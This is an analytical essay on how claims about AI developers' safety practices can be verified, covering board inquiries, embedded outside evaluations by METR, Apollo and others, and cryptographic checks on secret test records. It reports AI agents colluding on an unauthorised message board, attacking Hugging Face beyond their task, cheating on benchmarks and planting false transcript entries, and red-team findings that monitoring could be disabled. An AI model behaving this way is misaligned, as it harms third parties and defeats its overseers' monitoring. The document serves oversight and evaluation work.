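Some of the evidence had come from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to executives. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo's length therefore made it look better supported than it was. Sutskever also said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

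In December 2023, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events around Sam Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

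The summary states that the decision to remove Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This describes the old directors' motives, not whether OpenAI's products were safe or whether managers had told the board the truth about them. The summary also says that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, but not whether Altman had been less than candid.

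Two of the directors who had removed Sam Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, complained in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify WilmerHale's conclusion and hadn't shown the firm's report even to its employees. Toner also said on a podcast that month that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account doesn't necessarily contradict WilmerHale's, because directors can lose trust in someone who misinforms them about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

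OpenAI treats the review as settling the matter. Bret Taylor, the new chair, called the episode "simply a breakdown in trust". He and Larry Summers, who together led the special committee, replied to the critics in *The Economist* that both critics had given ample input, and that the findings rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. That last claim goes further than the published summary, which states what the old board was worried about but not whether its worries were justified.

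The review met several of the standards for a sound inquiry. An outside firm did the work, had plenty of documents and witnesses, and criticised the old board without accusing it of bad faith. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding against him would have reopened a crisis they had just helped to end. The summary mentions no technical experts and doesn't list the allegations that WilmerHale examined. It is reasonable evidence about why the old board acted, but it offers very little evidence about whether any particular safety claim was true.

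### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and later made it an independent committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee became part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can require safety measures and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and can attend the business's board meetings only as an observer.

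The clearest of these powers concerns releases, but the engineer's claim is about tests that happen earlier. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could ask for the monitoring records, but only if it knows about the problem. OpenAI says company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations, and the compliance team decides whether to send it a staff member's concern.

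Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose main power is electing directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), it elects four of the seven, but one of those seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. If he had been accused, the trust's directors could not have outvoted his side. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check all of the trustees' powers.

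The scaling policy gives the trust further powers over Anthropic's Risk Reports, its regular assessments of how dangerous its models are. Both the board and the trust must approve a report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. If trustees heard that a Risk Report's claims about monitoring were false, they could ask outside reviewers to examine those claims. But the policy promises updates on staff reports only to the board, and the briefings it promises the trust are about Risk Reports.

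Anthropic's planned stock market listing would also limit the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the trust would still elect most directors. Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If a claim accused the founders, the trustees' independence would depend partly on the consent of the people they were investigating.

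## Outside investigators given access inside the company

A board that can't trust its managers to investigate a claim can bring in outsiders, and so can managers who want the public to believe them. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually by working in its offices. They publish their conclusions without revealing the developer's secrets. Such a team at the engineer's company could have checked whether a monitor was attached to the tests she named.

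The method is new to AI, though nuclear power, banking and meat production have long had on-site inspectors. Outsiders used to test AI models mainly through remote interfaces before release, which told them little about how a company ran its own experiments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation company that wanted the job of embedded evaluator, but its point holds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment of a leading AI developer to March 2026.

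### From secret evidence to a public finding

The process has roughly seven steps:

1. The evaluators and the company agree on a scope: which questions, dates and systems the review will cover.
2. The company gives the evaluators access to systems, documents and people.
3. The evaluators compare what staff say with the documents, and both with the systems.
4. They give the company a private report, secrets included, so that it can correct errors and repair weaknesses.
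5. The company asks for redactions, and the two sides look for wording that both can accept.
6. The evaluators publish what is left, together with a redaction statement, which tells readers whether anything removed from the report mattered to its conclusions.
7. If the company ignores a serious finding, the evaluators escalate it to the board or a government body.

At the third step, an evaluator can do better than a journalist or lawyer who has only met the insider. A manager who says that every test has a monitor may only be repeating a written policy. The test records are better evidence of whether the monitor ran, though evaluators still need staff to explain what the records leave out.

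The company has some control over every step. It has the most control at the start, when the scope is set, because leaving a question out means there are no findings on it to redact later.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the best public test of the process, an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them as a contractor. OpenAI's security team later suspected Greenblatt of receiving leaked design details. The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on its premises over three visits, and published their report on 26 August.

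The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely stopped.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they collaborated. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour.

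The agreement left out much of what a regulator would want to know. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs, or study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the agreement covered neither matter.

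The report therefore neither confirms nor refutes the warning about poor monitoring that two employees reportedly gave executives. A second exercise came closer to testing that warning. From 21 July to 11 August, one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, say they focused on how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. But they studied the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while the employees reportedly gave their warning months before the Hugging Face breach, so the findings bear on the warning only indirectly.

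### How the investigators checked the evidence

Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample may give a distorted picture of the agents because it leaves out those that used the board without taking part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

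The team then checked whether their dataset was nearly complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the point where each was written. They concluded that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the team had records of a little over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had small gaps. This is a good check because it compares two records of the same events, though it would not have revealed a message missing from both.

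The investigators couldn't read all this material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One reader would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

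GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues say they noticed no lies in its analysis but might have missed them. The main counts are fairly reliable, because they come from simple searches and the two sets of records can be compared. The findings about agents' motives are less reliable. For example, an AI classified 97 of 100 agents as having joined the attack partly to learn how their test was scored, but nobody had time to check that classification closely.

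METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. The team could not have done the work in the time it had without that free use.

### What OpenAI could remove

The parties agreed beforehand that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as such. OpenAI also removed some figures and background on how it had trained and used the main model.

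The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes a redaction, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This is useful because the investigators stake their reputation on a specific claim. A reader who trusts them can rule out the possibility that OpenAI cut a passage that would have reversed a finding.

The statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the text. It doesn't cover evidence that the investigators never saw, answers to questions they had agreed not to ask, or changes they made in response to OpenAI's feedback. Wijk and colleagues say those changes included corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

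They add in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. Few investigators would admit this influence, and the admission helps readers decide what to trust. Concern for a good relationship could easily lead investigators to soften their wording or make an awkward fact less prominent, but it would be less likely to make them change a count of transcripts. The report's praise for OpenAI, including its remark that the exercise set "an excellent precedent", deserves some scepticism.

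### The argument over access

Critics said three people were far too few and the scope was too narrow. They objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not rerun events under different conditions. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent when the company under investigation could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators back. They wanted evaluators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

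METR reports that OpenAI widened the investigators' access twice. The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back in early August to clear up questions from their first report, and again in mid-August after their second report noted that the data were incomplete. The investigators had mistaken a recurring label in the messages for the name of a project phase, and they learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. OpenAI also told them that it had blocked its own researchers from using the main model.

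This largely answers the complaint about data, but not the ones about dates and questions, which stayed the same. OpenAI may have had a good security reason to restrict access to the model, but the same questions remain unanswered even if the restriction applies to everyone. The sequence of visits also suggests that other evaluators could describe gaps in the evidence in a draft, which would give the company a reason to fill them before publication.

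### How METR's other assessments compare

METR carried out several assessments in 2026, and they differ a good deal in what the evaluators saw and what the public then learned:

| Assessment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, March | One METR employee for three weeks, covering some of the monitoring systems | METR disclosed that it had found several unknown vulnerabilities |
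| *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, over a one-month window | A joint report with one redaction statement for all four companies |
| Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, July to August | Three people for six days, with about 1,300 transcripts | A long report with some redactions, ten days after the last visit ended |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, July to August | Two people for three weeks, with internal code, documents and about a dozen interviews | A 61-page internal report, then a public post ten weeks after the work ended |
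| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, August to October | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Main conclusions public, most of the key evidence removed |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a redaction statement much like the one in the OpenAI investigation. It says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, no participating company removed anything important to the conclusions. A joint report also shows which companies took part, but not which ones declined METR's invitation.

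The last assessment in the table, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains a very different statement. The evaluators say they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help its competitors move faster. The published report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

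According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had far more time inside Anthropic than the investigators had at OpenAI, but outsiders can check less of its conclusion and have to take more of it on METR's word. This isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, because evaluators with deeper access see more information that a competitor would want.

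METR used its access to test one of Anthropic's public statements. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

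In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. An outsider reading only the public report would have had little basis for either judgement. An insider who thought the public wording was misleading could have pointed METR to the paragraph and let it compare the wording with the non-public information it had seen.

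### GovAI's design choices

Most of the authors of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* work at GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. They break the design of an assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, model alignment | All three as a minimum |
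| How do they gather information? | Through systems, people and documents | All of these, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
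| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them beforehand |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and the government if those fail |

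Charnock and colleagues also want companies to give evaluators any further information they request, or a specific reason for refusing. They say a company should have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators should keep editorial control so that the company can't remove a finding for being unfavourable. By this standard, OpenAI's right to redact anything non-public in the Hugging Face report was much too broad.

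The proposal for continuous assessment doesn't stress one of its advantages for insiders. An evaluator who reads logs every week, like the resident inspector at a nuclear plant, can look at a disputed test without revealing that anybody complained. But evaluators who spend months beside the same company staff may come to share their outlook, so the evaluating organisation should probably rotate its evaluators.

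Companies have reasonable objections too. Evaluators working on site may see trade secrets unrelated to the review, and staff have to find time to answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and imposing a cooling-off period before they can take jobs where the secrets would be valuable. Interviews with employees should still be unsupervised, because otherwise few employees will say anything their managers wouldn't like.

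Escalation is the least developed part of current practice. Rein and Kaufman's 61-page report went to OpenAI researchers and security staff, who are the right people to repair a monitor but not to decide what happens if executives refuse to fund the work. Charnock and colleagues name OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as possible recipients for serious or unresolved concerns. They also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and to report its progress.

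### What the companies promised and what they have done

In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues report general support, which involves very little commitment, from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

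Anthropic was the first company to give outside investigators this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company announced on 15 October that it had brought six METR staff into its offices and given them company equipment and workspace. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes the same arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

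On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its access is "scoped" but that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
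- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a kind of training that rewards a model for success), and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
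- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI presents these agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that plausible. He adds that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger September pledge and appears to be retreating from it. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but says that access to selected resources for selected projects falls short of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That is useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public little independent checking.

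Compliance with the accord therefore depends partly, so far, on how OpenAI itself interprets it. A later phase with wider access could satisfy both the accord and the pledge, but an outsider assessing a claim in December 2026 has to go by the access evaluators have now.

Some of the new terms are better than those of the summer. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess.

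Under one term of its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose the engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that nobody monitored a test. If the evaluator finds the gap in the monitoring records, Apollo can report it. If the evaluator can't access those records and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from published gossip, but it also makes an employee's evidence of little use to the public unless Apollo can access records that confirm it.

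This has already become a practical problem. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo could say so less than three weeks after the announcement because it had the right to describe its limits.

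### Where the process can fail

A company can steer an honest investigation by choosing its questions. OpenAI's seventh question was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. It was a fair question, and the answer was largely yes, because roughly 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. But outsiders had built the benchmark, while OpenAI had trained the models, and the investigation did not cover the effect of that training. A reader could therefore blame the benchmark more than the company, even if every sentence in the report were true. Publishing the excluded questions, as Wijk and colleagues did, partly addresses this.

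Companies also choose which incidents outsiders get to investigate. Suppose a company has 50 incidents, 10 of which involve a serious management failure. It invites evaluators to review 30 of the 40 minor ones and two of the 10 serious ones. Even if every review is accurate, only about 6% of the published reviews will describe a serious failure, although the true rate is 20%. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. A company might never invite outsiders to investigate an incident with no outside victim, so insiders' reports are most needed for those incidents.

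Laws can reduce this freedom. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. The company still chooses the auditor, but it can't skip the audit in a year when its compliance was poor.

Evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate for access, and sometimes for computing power or future business. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face report is direct evidence that this dependence affects what they write. But criticism doesn't always end the relationship. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic let METR in again in August, and METR publicly disagreed with the company a second time. Still, a dispute over the wording of a risk estimate is a mild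 test, and an evaluator who had accused executives of lying might not be invited back.

Even a critical evaluator can leave some of the company's choices unexamined. In an updated version of that review, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Readers might easily assume that a reviewer who saw the private material had also approved keeping it private.

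Fixes made after an assessment need checking too. OpenAI told METR that it had patched all the vulnerabilities from the monitoring exercise that affected its production safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR has not evaluated this claim. Independent researchers found the flaws, but until someone checks the fixes, outsiders should treat them as the company's claim.

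Staff may be afraid to talk to evaluators. Five weeks after the Hugging Face report appeared, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its technical contact for METR. Whatever the reason, his successor will probably be careful about what they say. Evaluators can make talking safer by interviewing everyone who worked on a system, individually and without managers present, so that nobody stands out for having spoken. Written rules on what staff may share would also help, provided the company agrees to them before the assessment and doesn't change them during it.

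Finally, the records may be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they worked from copies and could not search OpenAI's storage. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. Direct access to the original systems would let an evaluator catch more of these problems. Cryptographic checks could show whether anyone had altered a record after a certain date, but not whether it was accurate when the system made it.

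## Checking a claim against secret records without releasing them

METR's investigators read OpenAI's secret records and then negotiated over what they could publish. A reviewer can sometimes avoid that negotiation by agreeing with the company on one question about the records and releasing only the answer. The technical and institutional arrangements that make this possible are called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) points out that the aim is ancient. A secret ballot reveals who won without revealing how each person voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can check a suitcase for explosives without revealing what else is in it.

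Proving one fact with an ordinary document means revealing others. A driver's licence, for example, proves your age but also shows your name and address. Similarly, an insider who wants to prove one number in a test log usually has to hand over the whole log, and then can't control what the reader does with the copy. Giving the log to a trusted intermediary helps, but then somebody has to oversee the intermediary.

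### An altered test result

Suppose a company tests a new model on 3 March by sending it 400 requests for help with weapons. The log records that the model helped with 31 of them. In April, the committee that decides whether to release the model receives a supposed copy of the log, which shows the model helping with only three. An engineer who ran the test sees the copy and tells a regulator that somebody altered the results. The company denies it and won't release the log because the model's answers are dangerous.

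Trask and Bluemke's paper divides structured transparency into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. Each does a different job in checking the engineer's claim:

| Part | In a letter | In the altered-log case |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy: others can process information without reading it | The envelope | A reviewer can compare the files without seeing the dangerous answers |
| Output privacy: nobody can work back from the answer to the data | Leaving sensitive details out of the letter | The answer is only "match" or "no match" |
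| Input verification: the recipient can check where the information came from | The signature | The reviewer can confirm which log and which copy went into the comparison |
| Output verification: the recipient can check the processing | The wax seal | The reviewer can confirm that the agreed program produced the answer |
| Flow governance: nobody can change the arrangement alone | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the question or run extra comparisons without the other's consent |

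On paper, verification and privacy conflict, because an auditor normally has to read the accounts to check them. Several cryptographic tools reduce that conflict.

### Committing to the log

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

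On the evening of 3 March, the company adds a long, secret random number to the log, hashes the result and gives the hash to an outside body. This is called a hash commitment. The random number stops people from checking guesses about the log against the hash. Without it, someone who knew everything in the log except the number of failures could hash all 401 possible versions and see which one matched.

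The commitment proves that the log existed in exactly this form by the time the company handed over the hash. Anyone relying on it has to trust the outside body's record of the date, although publishing the hash in several places removes most of the need for that trust. Making the commitment takes little computing, since a laptop can hash a gigabyte in seconds. But the company has to make it before a dispute starts, so a regulator would have to require one for every test.

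### Running the comparison

Somebody now has to hash the committee's copy, with the same random number, and see whether the result equals the hash from 3 March. If the company does this alone, it can report whatever answer it likes. If the reviewer does it, the reviewer has to handle the file. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, lets them do it together. In outline, following the design that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe:

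1. The reviewer and the company agree on a short program that hashes the file, compares the result with the commitment, and prints only "match" or "no match".
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs a report of those hashes, using a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built into it. This report is called a remote attestation.
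4. Each side checks the signature, makes sure that the report is fresh, and confirms that the hashes belong to the software they agreed on.
5. The company sends in the committee's copy and the random number, both encrypted. The program prints its answer, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its key.

The attestation proves that the agreed software was running in a genuine enclave. The reviewer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, somebody has to check the software for flaws, and the computer has to be physically secure. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, that can extract an enclave's secrets if the attacker can attach a device to the machine's memory. It notes that such attacks are harder in closely guarded data centres. The guards offer little protection if they work for the accused company, so a disputed comparison should run on a computer that someone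 else controls.

A well-configured enclave slows a computer down only a little. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same AI workloads with and without the protection. Running a model took about 1–3% longer with a good configuration and 30–40% longer with a bad one, while training on eight chips took 10–13% longer. Both work for a confidential-computing firm, and they did not test whether the protection holds. For one small file, the slowdown is negligible anyway.

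The company could defeat this check by giving the program the original log instead of the committee's altered copy, which would produce a "match". To prevent this, a member of the committee could supply the copy. If the engineer noted the hash of the committee's file when she saw it, the reviewer could also use that hash to check that the company had supplied the same file. A hash reveals almost nothing about the contents of a long log, so it's far safer to keep than a copy, though she should still ask a lawyer first.

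"No match" can also have an innocent explanation. Someone may have corrected a misspelt label or saved the file in a different format, either of which changes the whole hash. If the company committed to each of the 400 results separately, the program could show how many had changed, though this would reveal a little more.

Suppose the regulator thinks the engineer's claim is 44% likely before the comparison, a company that had altered the results would manage to substitute the wrong file 20% of the time, and harmless edits would cause a mismatch in 10% of honest cases. A mismatch would then be eight times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, and would raise the claim's probability to 86%. A match would lower it to 15%. If a committee member supplied the file, so that the company couldn't switch it, a match would almost rule out the claim that somebody had altered the log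 after 3 March.

### Proving something without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind friend suspects that two balls, one red and one green, are identical. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who sees colours can always tell, while a bluffer would have to guess and would get through 20 rounds only about once in a million attempts. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red.

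Cryptographers can do something similar for computations. The company commits to a file or a model, and its software produces a proof that a particular calculation on that file or model gave a particular answer. In the altered-log case, the company could prove that the results in the committee's copy matched those in the committed log, without showing either to the reviewer. The reviewer has to trust the mathematics and the proof-checking software, and still has to make sure that the company committed to the right files.

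Proofs about whole AI models take much more computation than proofs about a log. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove that the model had produced an output, and the proof took about 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But its proofs include some of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and internal values, so it gives up some secrecy.

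Some of the work has to be done only once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about how a company trained a model, notes that a company can commit to a released model's weights once and reuse the commitment in later audits.

These proofs also don't necessarily protect both sides' secrets. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) presents a system that hides a model's weights from an auditor but not the auditor's prompt from the company. An auditor who wants to keep test questions secret would need an enclave or another method.

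### Protecting people in a total

Differential privacy is useful when the regulator wants a total, such as how many employees have reported altered results. A computer adds random noise to the true count and publishes the noisy count. Adding or removing one person's report then can't change the probability of any published answer by more than a fixed factor.

If that factor is 1.65, the published count will typically be off by about two. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that the engineer had complained could raise that estimate to about 15% at most after seeing the count, even if he knew who all the other complainants were. Garbled survey answers protect people in much the same way. Whoever holds the true count and adds the noise still has to be trustworthy, unless an enclave does both.

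Differential privacy makes answers less accurate. An error of two hardly matters in a count of 200 but makes a count of one useless, so the method can't help settle whether somebody altered a single log. The protection also weakens with each answer. Ten answers about the same reports could together shift the odds by a factor of 148, so somebody has to limit the number of questions. Exact yes-or-no answers need a limit too, because 20 of them are enough to pick out one record from a million.

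### What a match can miss

A company can get a "match" for every file it has committed to and still have misled its release committee. For example, it might run a test five times and log only the best result. If the model had a 30% chance of passing each time, it would have an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Requiring the company to number its tests and include the previous hash in each new commitment would reveal whether anyone later removed a test from the series, but not whether the company left a test out from the start.

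The log may also be false from the start. If faulty grading software marks dangerous answers as safe, the commitment preserves the mistake. It would also preserve the false entries that METR's investigators found in OpenAI's transcripts, if the agents had written them before anyone computed a hash.

The reviewer may also ask the wrong question. Suppose a manager replaced the hardest requests with easy ones on 2 March, the day before the test, and nobody altered the results afterwards. The comparison would correctly return "match". The company could then truthfully announce that an independent cryptographic check had found no tampering, and most people would think the model had been cleared. Trask and Bluemke warn that these tools can enforce a flow of information without making it a good one, and that we must always ask "ideal for whom?" The engineer should help choose the question. She might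 suggest also comparing the list of requests with the list used for the company's previous model.

### Trials on AI systems

The following trials tested whether a company and an outside evaluator could run a safety test together while each kept its own material secret. None tested an insider's allegation, but checking one against secret records would require many of the same methods.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions, so neither side risked anything valuable. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on the same call. Moving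 the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs a test in an enclave and publishes a signed record linking the result to hashes of the exact model, test program and questions. Users can then confirm that they are talking to the model that the auditor tested. An insider who claimed that a company had tested one model and released another could cite the mismatch between the two models' hashes as evidence.

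The prototype ran on ordinary processors because its enclaves didn't support GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. Moving from a GPU to an ordinary processor made the test about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave roughly doubled the cost again. It was also about 100 times slower than the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model, a version of Llama 3.1, to save memory, and it scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59% uncompressed. They expect enclaves on GPUs to cut the extra cost to as little as fivefold, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest it can be far lower.

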